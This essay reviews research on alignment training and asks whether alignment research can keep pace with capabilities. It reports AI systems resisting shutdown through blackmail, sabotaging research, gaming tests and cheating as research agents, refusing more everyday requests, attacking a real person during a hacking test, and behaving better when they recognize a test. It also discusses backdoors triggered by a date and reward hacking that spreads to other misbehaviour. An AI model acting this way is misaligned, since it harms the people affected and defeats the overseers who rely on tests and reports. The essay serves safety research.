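In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a made-up scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to remove this behavior from Claude Sonnet 4. Their main tests gave the model a chance to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

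The researchers first generated thousands of scenarios much like the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, but training on them barely helped. They then gave the model temporary instructions that led it to discuss its values as it wrote its answers, and removed the instructions before training on the new transcripts. The actions in the two sets were equally good, but training on the second set, which also contained reasons, worked much better.

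Another dataset put the user rather than the AI in the dilemma. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model gave thoughtful advice. In the tests, by contrast, the model acted on its own with software tools.

| Training data | Tokens | Harmful choices on the three tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
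| Test-like scenarios, good actions with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. As the last step in preparing it, Claude rewrote every answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of harmful choices was 19 percent.

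The two kinds of training data differed most in their effect on separate automated audits, which look for a wider range of misbehavior. Training on test-like scenarios did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure. Anthropic had trained its product Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled one. Still, training on test-like scenarios can lead a model to pass the test while most of its misbehavior remains.

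Kutasov and colleagues think the original fault arose because Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, so in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave. Their evidence is that the model misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They also tried to change what the model expected of AIs directly. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

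If the fault was a gap in the alignment training, the amount of that training a model needs depends on what else developers teach it. Chat data was enough for models that only chatted, but companies are now quickly adding new kinds of tasks to capabilities training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that the standard safety data may not carry over to these tasks as well as it used to. Adding descriptions of tools to the safety chats produced a small but significant improvement, even though the model didn't need to use the tools.

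### Which documents come first

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a way to influence which goal a model learns when several would fit its training data. Between pretraining and post-training, they added a midtraining stage that trained the model on documents about its "model spec", a developer's description of how it should behave.

In the first experiment, two copies of a small Llama model trained on documents that gave different reasons why an assistant might prefer cream cheese to Brie. One set attributed the preference to a belief in affordable goods, and the other to a fondness for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first copy tended to choose cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations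 fit both values, and the earlier documents determined which one each copy generalized.

The researchers then used the method on a more serious problem. In the tests, a model working as a company's email agent discovered that it might be replaced, and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The model had first trained on 41 million tokens of documents that explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. It had then trained on examples of simple conversations that followed the spec.

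Training on both the documents and the examples cut Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent and Qwen3-32B's from 54 to 7 percent. Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to these results. A strong alternative, which skipped the documents and used examples in which the model reasoned in writing before it answered, left the rates at 48 and 14 percent.

Without the documents, the models also needed 10 to 60 times as many examples in later training to reach the same result, depending on the model and the type of example. But that estimate rests on a single training run at each size. When Qwen3-32B had enough examples with written reasoning, it did about as well without the documents, though both versions were then so close to zero that the test couldn't distinguish them. The benefit is therefore well supported for developers with few examples, but uncertain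 for large companies that can generate as many as they like.

The content of the spec mattered too. With a spec that contained only rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action in 20 percent of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12 percent, and explaining the reasons for the original rules reduced it to 2 percent. Like the advice experiment, this suggests that a model generalizes better from data that includes the reasons an action is right.

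### Rewards for good behavior

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that reinforcement learning can also produce broad improvements. They replaced 5 percent of the data in an OpenAI model's normal reinforcement learning with difficult conversations about health, law, engineering and other subjects. Another model graded the answers for traits such as truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm, and openness to correction. They trained a comparison model on the normal data alone, using the same computing power.

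The model with the new data did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and social benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The model didn't get worse at other work. Its score on a test of realistic software engineering rose from 23 to 31 percent, and it did better on graduate-level science questions.

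A second version, trained only on conversations about health, still improved on 17 of 19 tests, including programming problems that a model can pass only by cheating. Its score for avoiding such cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 (best). Training on health conversations therefore reduced cheating in programming, though plenty remained.

These gains came from the rewards, not the choice of conversation topics. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten tests they checked. This is some evidence that making a product more helpful won't produce this kind of alignment by itself.

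The new model was slightly less helpful to users, refusing 2.7 percent of everyday requests, up from 1.5 percent. It also refused much more often on the alignment tests, but this doesn't explain the whole gain. On questions that neither the old model nor the new one refused, the new one still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

Many tests are needed because a good score on one alignment test seems to be a poor guide to the score on another. Across OpenAI's models, the average correlation between scores on two alignment tests was only about 0.11, while *Safetywashing* found an average of about 0.68 between capabilities tests. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models. The researchers do find some shared structure in the alignment scores, which fits their result that training on a few broad traits helps in many places.

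### Alignment data in pretraining

Developers could also teach good behavior earlier in training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites research in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behavior learned in fine-tuning, while behavior learned in pretraining lasted much longer.

The pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues was partly a test of this idea. Training on documents about well-behaved AIs cut harmful choices from 45 to 9 percent, but they had written thousands of documents for each of the 2,671 test questions, so the training data closely resembled the test. They also asked 1,503 questions from an AI safety textbook. They had written no documents for these questions, and harmful choices still fell from 40 to 6 percent.

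The effect largely survived post-training. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the extra documents chose the harmful option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for a model that had the same post-training but not the documents. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. Removing text about AI from the training data helped less than adding good examples, lowering harmful choices only from 45 to 31 percent.

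These models had 6.9 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions. In March 2026, OpenAI tried the documents on a stronger model, about the size of its o4-mini, and got much weaker results. It trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another on the same amount about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning problems.

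The copies still differed in the expected direction on the original multiple-choice questions, but less than in the earlier experiment. On most chat tests, documents about well-behaved AIs and documents about badly behaved AIs led to similar scores, which were at least as high as with no documents. On agent tests, the three copies had about the same average score. One possible explanation is that both kinds of documents made the model more familiar with alignment failures.

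OpenAI's result shows that success on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to a model's actions. It doesn't show that alignment data in pretraining is useless, because OpenAI added the documents after ordinary pretraining and left out safety training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether the effects of such data survive post-training.

The difference may be partly due to what the later training rewards. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behavior, while OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers. Companies that train leading models do a great deal of reinforcement learning for correct answers.

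### Harm from narrow training

Small amounts of training can also make a model much worse, as in the insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) that surprised Yudkowsky. Jagadeesh and colleagues saw misbehavior spread in the same way when they trained a model to give bad medical advice. Its score on general questions about its goals and values fell by 46 percentage points, compared with 7 points for a model that had first received their beneficial training. But the model that fell by 46 points had had no reinforcement learning, so a large amount of any reinforcement learning might have protected it equally well.

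Even harmless training data can have this effect. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* describes a model that learned the kind goals of the robot hero in *Terminator 2*. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted the murderous goals of the robot in the first film. A search of the training data for bad behavior would have found nothing, because the model drew the connection between 1984 and those goals from information about the films it had learned earlier.

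The work of MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) is more relevant to ordinary product development. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team gave models documents about ways to cheat on tasks, then used reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had rewarded, including trying to sabotage safety research.

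Companies can reward cheating by accident, as the Qwen Team did. One remedy is to tell the model during training that cheating is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to disobey instructions by cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced misbehavior beyond the cheating itself, and that ordinary fine-tuning afterward worked less well. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals*, such fine-tuning did not carry over beyond situations that resembled a chat.

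These results limit what a developer can conclude from a figure like "5 percent of the training data", because the effect of that 5 percent also depends on what the other 95 percent teaches. If the other tasks reward cheating, the developer may need much more alignment data for the same result, or may have to fix the tasks. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from cheating in training tasks that encourage it.

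### A model that condemned its own action

Anthropic's researchers differ in emphasis on how well alignment training generalizes. Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues reported encouraging results on ethical advice, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment rather than an experimental result, but it comes from a team that investigates the failures of Anthropic's models. It is compatible with the earlier results because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and highlighted the ones that generalized best.

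An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute shows how narrow the effect can be. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The attempt caused no real-world harm. The model had referred to the maintainer as a simulated character, so one explanation is that it mistook a real person for a simulated one.

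Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, checked this by recreating the situation in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the person was real and outside the test, then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue its task. With about four pieces of evidence, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside its instructions. But when it was left to continue its task, it kept attacking in every trial, even with all 16 pieces. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

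Better knowledge of the facts therefore changed the model's answers much more than its actions. Six of the seven models tested showed this gap to some degree, though its size depended on how the researchers worded the question. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than the others for believing that the person was simulated, and every invalid reason supported continuing the task.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't know enough about how Anthropic trained it to confirm this. By May 2026, Anthropic was using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every new product, so Mythos 5 was probably trained with some of them. If so, methods that nearly eliminated blackmail in fictional scenarios didn't prevent a serious failure in a different situation. But the incident involved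 only one type of work, and hacking tests may be unusually confusing because they often do contain simulated targets.

### When a model recognizes the test

All of these experiments judge alignment by a model's behavior in tests. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, training that makes it better at recognizing tests will improve its score without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose a model always behaves well in the share s of tests that it recognizes, and misbehaves at a rate m in the rest. The test then reports

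measured rate = (1 − s) × m

If a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the tests it doesn't recognize and in none of the tests it does, and it recognizes one test in ten, the measured rate of misbehavior is 9 percent. If it learns to recognize nine in ten, the measured rate falls to 1 percent, although the model is still just as likely to misbehave when it doesn't recognize a test.

Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on Anthropic's existing tests of misalignment. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when researchers partly suppressed the activity inside the model associated with recognizing a test, it misbehaved about 8 percent of the time.

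The same problem makes the progress since Mythos 5 hard to judge. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each tried to attack an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of trials, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent, and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models also mentioned much more often that they might be in a test of alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 percent of trials, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement is real.

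The formula roughly implies that if Mythos 5.1 still attacked in 60 percent of the trials it didn't recognize, it would have to recognize 99.5 percent of all trials to reach a measured rate of 0.3 percent. That is very demanding, so I would be surprised if recognition fully explained the low rate.

 But a model can recognize a test without writing that it has, and the trials don't show how often this happened.

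Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable sign of whether a model recognizes a test. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Counting how often a model mentions a test may therefore miss more cases in newer models.

Tests based on real use help because their requests contain nothing artificial that would let a model recognize them as tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests that Jagadeesh and colleagues used came from real conversations or users' reports. Their model improved on 14 of these, so at least part of the gain probably reaches ordinary users. But the average gain on the 16 tests was 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37. Some of that difference could come from the model recognizing the other tests as tests, from the choice of topics, or from a comparison model that already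 behaved well in ordinary conversations, which left less room for improvement.

Simulations can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it wouldn't do to a real person. GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32 percent of the simulated challenges, but in 89 percent of trials it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated.

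### Training effort and research effort

Once researchers know which fault to fix and have good data, the training itself is remarkably cheap. The 41 million tokens of documents that Li and colleagues used are a convenient example. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on them takes

6 × 32 billion × 41 million ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that takes one chip about five and a half hours and costs $22 at $4 an hour. The later examples and writing the documents cost extra, but the total is still tiny compared with the cost of pretraining. For known faults with good tests, a small amount of training can therefore greatly reduce measured misbehavior.

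Besides the successful training run, research effort includes discovering the fault, working out its cause, building a test for it, trying datasets that failed, and checking that the fix works elsewhere. Suppose five researchers spend six months on this and try 40 datasets. If each researcher costs $300,000 a year, their labor costs $750,000, while 40 training runs at $22 each cost $880. The successful run would be about 1/34,000 of the total cost.

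A dataset that is 28 times as efficient as another saves computing power, which was already a small part of the cost, so it doesn't make alignment research 28 times as productive. Finding the better dataset may still be valuable, because a company can reuse it on later models and spread the research cost among them. How valuable depends on how long the dataset keeps working. Kutasov and colleagues saw improvements in every product they applied their methods to, but have no systematic evidence about how the methods will perform as models become more capable.

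Published results probably make research look more productive than it is, because teams have more reason to write about methods that worked. OpenAI's report on alignment documents is an exception. A full account of research productivity would include the effort behind that report and behind unpublished failures.

AI systems may reduce the research effort needed to fix some faults. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 search the literature, propose training methods and try them on a smaller model. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip and cost roughly $2. The system worked on ten faults, including deception and flattery, and its best methods also helped on tests it hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those from 28 experienced researchers,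 who had up to eight hours each. Giving the system the researchers' ideas at the start didn't improve its results.

Eight hours of work doesn't show that the system can replace a team that works on a problem for months. Chen and colleagues also chose faults that public tests can already measure, so the system could check each attempt without a person's judgment. They contrast these with problems such as supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily evaluate. For those problems, a researcher can't just run another $2 experiment and check the score, because finding a trustworthy way to score the result is a large part of the research.

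## Can faster progress per unit of effort make up for less effort?

Alignment research can keep up with less effort if each unit of effort achieves enough, but the advantage would probably have to be large. If capabilities research gets 20 times the effort, the required advantage in a simple model is between 4.5-fold and 20-fold. Nobody has measured the actual advantage, because the two fields have no common unit of progress. AI systems that do research could make keeping up easier or harder, depending on which field they speed up more.

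### A break-even model

Suppose that progress in each field equals its productivity, p, times its effort, E, raised to a power k:

progress = p × E^k

This is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. The exponent k is at most 1 and describes diminishing returns, which occur because researchers duplicate one another's work or have already solved the easiest problems. Doubling the effort doubles the progress if k is 1, but increases it by only 41 percent if k is 0.5.

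Let r be the amount of alignment progress that each unit of capabilities progress makes necessary. Alignment keeps pace when

p_a / p_c ≥ r × (E_c / E_a)^k

where a stands for alignment and c for capabilities. With r equal to 1, alignment research needs the following advantage in productivity:

| Capabilities effort to alignment effort | k = 1 | k = 0.5 | k = 1, with 5% spillover | k = 0.5, with 5% spillover |
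| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 to 1 | 16 | 4 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| 20 to 1 | 20 | 4.5 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 100 to 1 | 100 | 10 | 17 | 4.1 |
| 300 to 1 | 300 | 17 | 19 | 4.3 |

Diminishing returns help the smaller field because it still has easy problems left to solve, though alignment may not have many. A very small field can also have increasing returns for a while, since new researchers can check the others' work. In that case k would be above 1 for alignment, and its small size would also reduce its progress per unit of effort.

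The last two columns assume that 5 percent of capabilities effort also helps alignment. At 20 to 1, that adds a second unit of alignment effort and halves the ratio. Spillover also caps the required advantage, at 20 when k equals 1, however lopsided the effort becomes, because alignment gains from every unit that goes to capabilities. At 100 to 1, spillover adds five units of alignment effort, while doubling the alignment budget would add only one.

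Spillover from alignment to capabilities matters much less in this model. If half of all alignment effort also advanced capabilities, the ratio of capabilities effort to alignment effort would rise only from 20:1 to 20.5:1. But the model treats all effort as equal, and a single discovery can have effects out of proportion to the work behind it, as RLHF did.

Keeping pace also isn't the same as being safe. If alignment is already behind, equal progress from now on leaves it behind.

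### Measuring progress

Capabilities researchers have a usable measure of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many tests into one scale to compare models that have never taken the same test. It then uses data on training compute to distinguish gains due to better methods from those due to larger training runs. According to Epoch AI's summary, developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability.

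Other estimates differ a lot. An earlier study of pretraining from 2012 to 2023 found a threefold improvement each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold yearly improvement for 2023 to 2025 by following the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. A commenter on the essay objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, account for most of this result. Their developers are widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less. The commenter expects that without those two models, the method would give roughly the older figures.

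The sixfold estimate could also be too low. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate compute more for recent models than for older ones, compute has grown more slowly than they think, and better methods must explain more of the improvement.

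These figures measure progress per year, not per unit of effort, so none of them is p_c, the productivity of capabilities research. If each year efficiency still improves sixfold while companies triple their research compute, each unit of that compute contributes less to the improvement than it did the year before.

A matching figure for alignment would be the yearly fall in the data or compute needed to reach a fixed level of alignment. One experiment by Chen and colleagues is a starting point for estimating it. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had found 2,400 examples that brought the early model to 65 percent on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training, reached 72 percent.

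For comparison, Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 preference pairs in 2024, and Meta's Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons in 2023. Taken at face value, the amount of data fell 125-fold in the two years after Tülu 3, or about 11-fold a year, which is faster than the sixfold gain for capabilities. Measured from Llama 2-Chat, it fell about eightfold a year.

These numbers are not very reliable. The early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only ten kinds of failure. The older datasets were also meant to make models generally helpful, not only safe. The calculation does show that measuring alignment progress would require testing models from different years in the same way, against the same standard of behavior.

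A single scale may not suit alignment. Ho and colleagues could combine capabilities tests because models that do well on one tend to do well on others. Scores on different alignment tests are much less correlated, at least across OpenAI's models. An average of these scores could rise because models flattered users less, even if they had also become more willing to sabotage users' work.

Alignment scores also have a maximum, unlike the capabilities scale. Chen and colleagues report what share of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closes. Once a method closes the whole gap, the score can't measure further progress, and it never covered failures that nobody had written a test for. Capabilities tests have this problem too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, in *AI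 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the testing organization METR. But it is difficult to design a harder test of a model's intentions, whereas developers can usually replace an easy programming test with a harder one.

A proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would avoid the need for a common unit. Companies would agree on limits for their models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, along with other measurements. No company would pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. Capabilities progress would therefore depend on alignment progress, however fast either was moving. Kaplan supports shared measures like these but points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still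 make its models much more capable. Somebody would also have to judge whether a company had reached a milestone.

### Stronger systems may need more alignment

The table assumes that r stays at 1, meaning that each advance in capabilities requires the same amount of new alignment progress, but that amount may well grow over time. People can still read much of what current models produce and catch some of the mistakes. As models take on longer and harder work, people will be able to check less of it, and the failures they miss could do more damage.

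Suppose that r doubles every year, k is 0.5, and the ratio of capabilities effort to alignment effort stays at 20 to 1. To keep pace, alignment research would need to be 4.5 times as productive as capabilities research today. That multiple would rise to 9 in one year and 36 in three.

There are also reasons for r to fall. More capable models already understand human values better, so developers may need less training to get a given improvement in behavior. In Anthropic's early experiments, helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted less in larger models. However, this evidence is about faults that researchers can see, and the case for a rising r rests mainly on hidden ones.

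The requirement could also rise suddenly. For example, a method that depends on people reading a model's reasoning would stop working once the model could do the same work without writing its reasoning down. Years of progress on that method would then be of very little use, and r would be high until researchers had a replacement.

### What capabilities research gives alignment

Alignment researchers can't study a system that doesn't exist yet. The 2022 essay *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position* argues that capabilities research can therefore be good for alignment. Its author had given up research on AI strategy because so much depended on what advanced AI would turn out to look like. Language models then gave alignment researchers something concrete to work on. For example, InstructGPT made up confident answers to questions it couldn't answer, which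 gave them a simple case of something like deception. Capabilities researchers also had a reason to care about this problem, since users want correct answers.

The essay also argues that if researchers held back now, computing power would keep growing, and capabilities might later advance in a sudden rush. On this view, starting earlier could spread the same advances over more years and leave alignment researchers more time with each generation of systems.

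One reply to the essay compares AI experiments to testing an engine. Learning that a new design runs surprisingly well gives an engineer only a few bits of information. To understand the engine, the engineer has to open it and measure temperature, pressure and friction inside, and most capabilities researchers don't do the equivalent. The essay's author answered that somebody has to build an engine before anybody can put sensors in it. Both points can be true, and together they imply that spillover is large only if alignment researchers have the time and access to study what capabilities researchers build.

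Another commenter thought the argument depends entirely on whether capabilities research now makes later progress more gradual. If it only brings advanced AI closer, alignment researchers lose several years of work and gain nothing, as if they had all been put to sleep for that time.

A third commenter made the trade-off concrete with invented numbers. Would alignment researchers rather have ten years, with access to the right kind of AI system only in the last two, or six years with access throughout? Suppose that a year with access is worth w years without it. Six years with access are better when

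6 × w > 8 + 2 × w

which is true when w is more than 2. In 2015, access to today's language models might easily have more than doubled what an alignment researcher could do in a year. It is harder to argue that access to next year's model would do the same now, because researchers have plenty left to learn from the models they have. A commenter made this point in 2022, and it has become stronger since, with so many more systems to study.

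Some capabilities work helps alignment much more than other work. Research that explains why a training method succeeds may help alignment researchers learn how to control the resulting model, while training a larger model in the same way mostly gives them a more dangerous model to study. Applying a flat 5 percent to all capabilities research ignores this difference, and nobody has measured the average.

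### Work that has to happen in sequence

The model adds up effort as if the order of the work didn't matter, but in Soares's toy example, the sequential work determines how long the whole program takes. In that example, 180 people could finish all the parallel work in five years, and the sequential work consists of four lines of research that each take one person 25 years. The program therefore takes 25 years with either 184 researchers or 10,000.

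Soares doubts that giving alignment far more people and money once dangerous systems are close would help with the hardest part, even if it fit a great many researcher-years into a few calendar years. Albert Einstein needed years to work out general relativity, and a thousand physicists couldn't have done it in a week. Soares also thinks that fields often build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in the old ideas but not attached to them, finds better ones. If alignment needs several rounds of this, five years won't be enough, no matter how many people work on it.

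How serious this is depends on what kind of work alignment requires. Many people can easily share the work of studying existing models' behavior or trying out datasets, and researchers found most of the training methods that work well today by trying out datasets. Developing a theory of what it means for a system to have a goal is much harder to divide. The 25-year figure is invented, and nobody knows whether alignment needs such a theory. If it does, no advantage of the kind shown in the table would be enough on a short schedule.

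AI could shorten sequential work by thinking faster. If it worked through each step ten times as fast as a person, 25 years of thought would take two and a half years. But faster thinking doesn't make experiments run faster. Chen and colleagues' training runs took about 30 minutes, so one agent could do up to 48 a day in sequence. They expect harder failures to appear only when a model works on a task for days. If each experiment takes three days, a researcher who needs every result before planning the next experiment can do at most about 120 a year.

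### When AI does the research

Automation raises productivity in both fields, but possibly not by the same amount. Let h be the share of research that still takes a person's time, and m how many times faster AI does the rest. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h) / m)

Suppose AI does its part 100 times as fast in both fields, but people still have to do 5 percent of capabilities research and 20 percent of alignment research. Capabilities research becomes about 17 times as fast, and alignment research only about 5 times. The advantage alignment needs at 20 to 1, with k equal to 0.5, then rises from 4.5 to about 16. If h, the share people still have to do, were the same in both fields, the required advantage wouldn't change. Both fields would still have less calendar time for anything AI can't speed up, such as passing laws.

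The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. The goal would be an AI system that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and probably much easier. People who can't solve the whole alignment problem themselves might still be able to build such a system, which could then help them with the rest.

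Carlsmith's main concern is whether people can tell good alignment research from bad. This is easiest when success means raising a number, such as a test score. Ordinary experimental science is harder to evaluate, but people have a good record of evaluating it, and much alignment research is of this kind. Conceptual work is the hardest, because often the only way to evaluate it is to think about it, and experts disagree about which existing work is good. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating the experimental work first. AI systems could then test ways of supervising AI, detecting sabotage and predicting how training generalizes, and people could use the results to automate conceptual work.

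Poor evaluation would also slow down automated capabilities research, so companies have a commercial reason to improve evaluation. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this but thinks the improvements might come too late, after AI has begun to speed up capabilities research. The plan could also fail for simpler reasons, such as a company not giving its automated alignment researchers enough time or computing power.

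A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replied that capabilities research has easier measures of success and can recover from failure. This is a serious problem for the plan. If an AI researcher proposes a bad way to speed up training, the next run is slow and the company tries something else. If it proposes a bad alignment method that passes every test, the company may apply that method to a system it can't correct afterward. Even if AI made mistakes equally often in both fields, people would have to spend more time checking the alignment work, so h would be larger.

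### Automated research in 2026

AI has made very large gains in both fields on tasks with a clear score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of capabilities research that the company runs on every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

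Anthropic's comparable result for alignment comes from a project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The strong model scored 0 percent if it did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 percent if it did as well as it does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. A group of Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

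Automated alignment research can also be cheap. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour each, while the human researchers earned $150. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. If all five agents on a problem worked the whole time, their labor cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's eight hours. But the contest favored the agents, because only they could improve their methods after seeing the scores, and their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

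Low prices don't give alignment an advantage by themselves, because capabilities researchers can hire the same agents. The result of the break-even model depends on whether the agents speed up one field more than the other, and two studies suggest that people are needed less when a good test already exists. Chen and colleagues found that giving agents a human idea to start from didn't help them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still play a pivotal role in AI-led research, especially in coming up with ideas. The findings may differ because Chen and colleagues asked their agents to raise scores on existing tests, while the agents in *Aligning Autoresearch* had to create new ones. Much of the unsolved work in alignment is finding something worth measuring, so alignment probably depends more on people than capabilities research does.

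That dependence may not last. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, took a direction that turned out to be a detour. It asked various Claude models what they would have done next, and another Claude judged whether their choices were better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 chose better 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. This shows that the models' judgment is improving, but not that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

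### Errors in automated alignment research

Chen and colleagues found that AI research agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others copied the format of the tests into their training data or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that current research agents aren't good enough at locating such cheating, so using one agent to check another doesn't solve the problem yet.

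Honest mistakes could be more dangerous than deliberate deception because they leave no sign of bad intent. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research intended to deceive anyone. Deciding whether a system is safe means combining many experiments and judging how relevant each one is. People can't easily check these judgments, so errors go unnoticed, and AI systems trained on similar data are likely to make the same ones.

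Suppose five studies each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. If all five come from copies of one AI model with the same blind spot, the chance could be as high as 20 percent, and a company that assumed independence would be far too confident. Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' errors to be more closely related and harder to find.

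In the break-even model, such errors make p_a look higher than it is. Ten times as many alignment papers could contain only three times as much real progress, and the company might not be able to tell. Capabilities research has less of this problem because a new model that doesn't work better usually disappoints its users.

Chen and colleagues are more optimistic about automation but share part of this concern. They expect alignment to keep improving but warn that it may do so more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training AI to predict which experiments will succeed, so that researchers can save slow experiments for the best ideas.

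### How companies divide AI labor

Outsiders know little about how much AI speeds up either field. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and the published result doesn't separate alignment from capabilities. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much better evidence, but Anthropic removed from the published version most of what METR found most informative, mainly to avoid helping other developers. METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained very unsure how to interpret even the full evidence.

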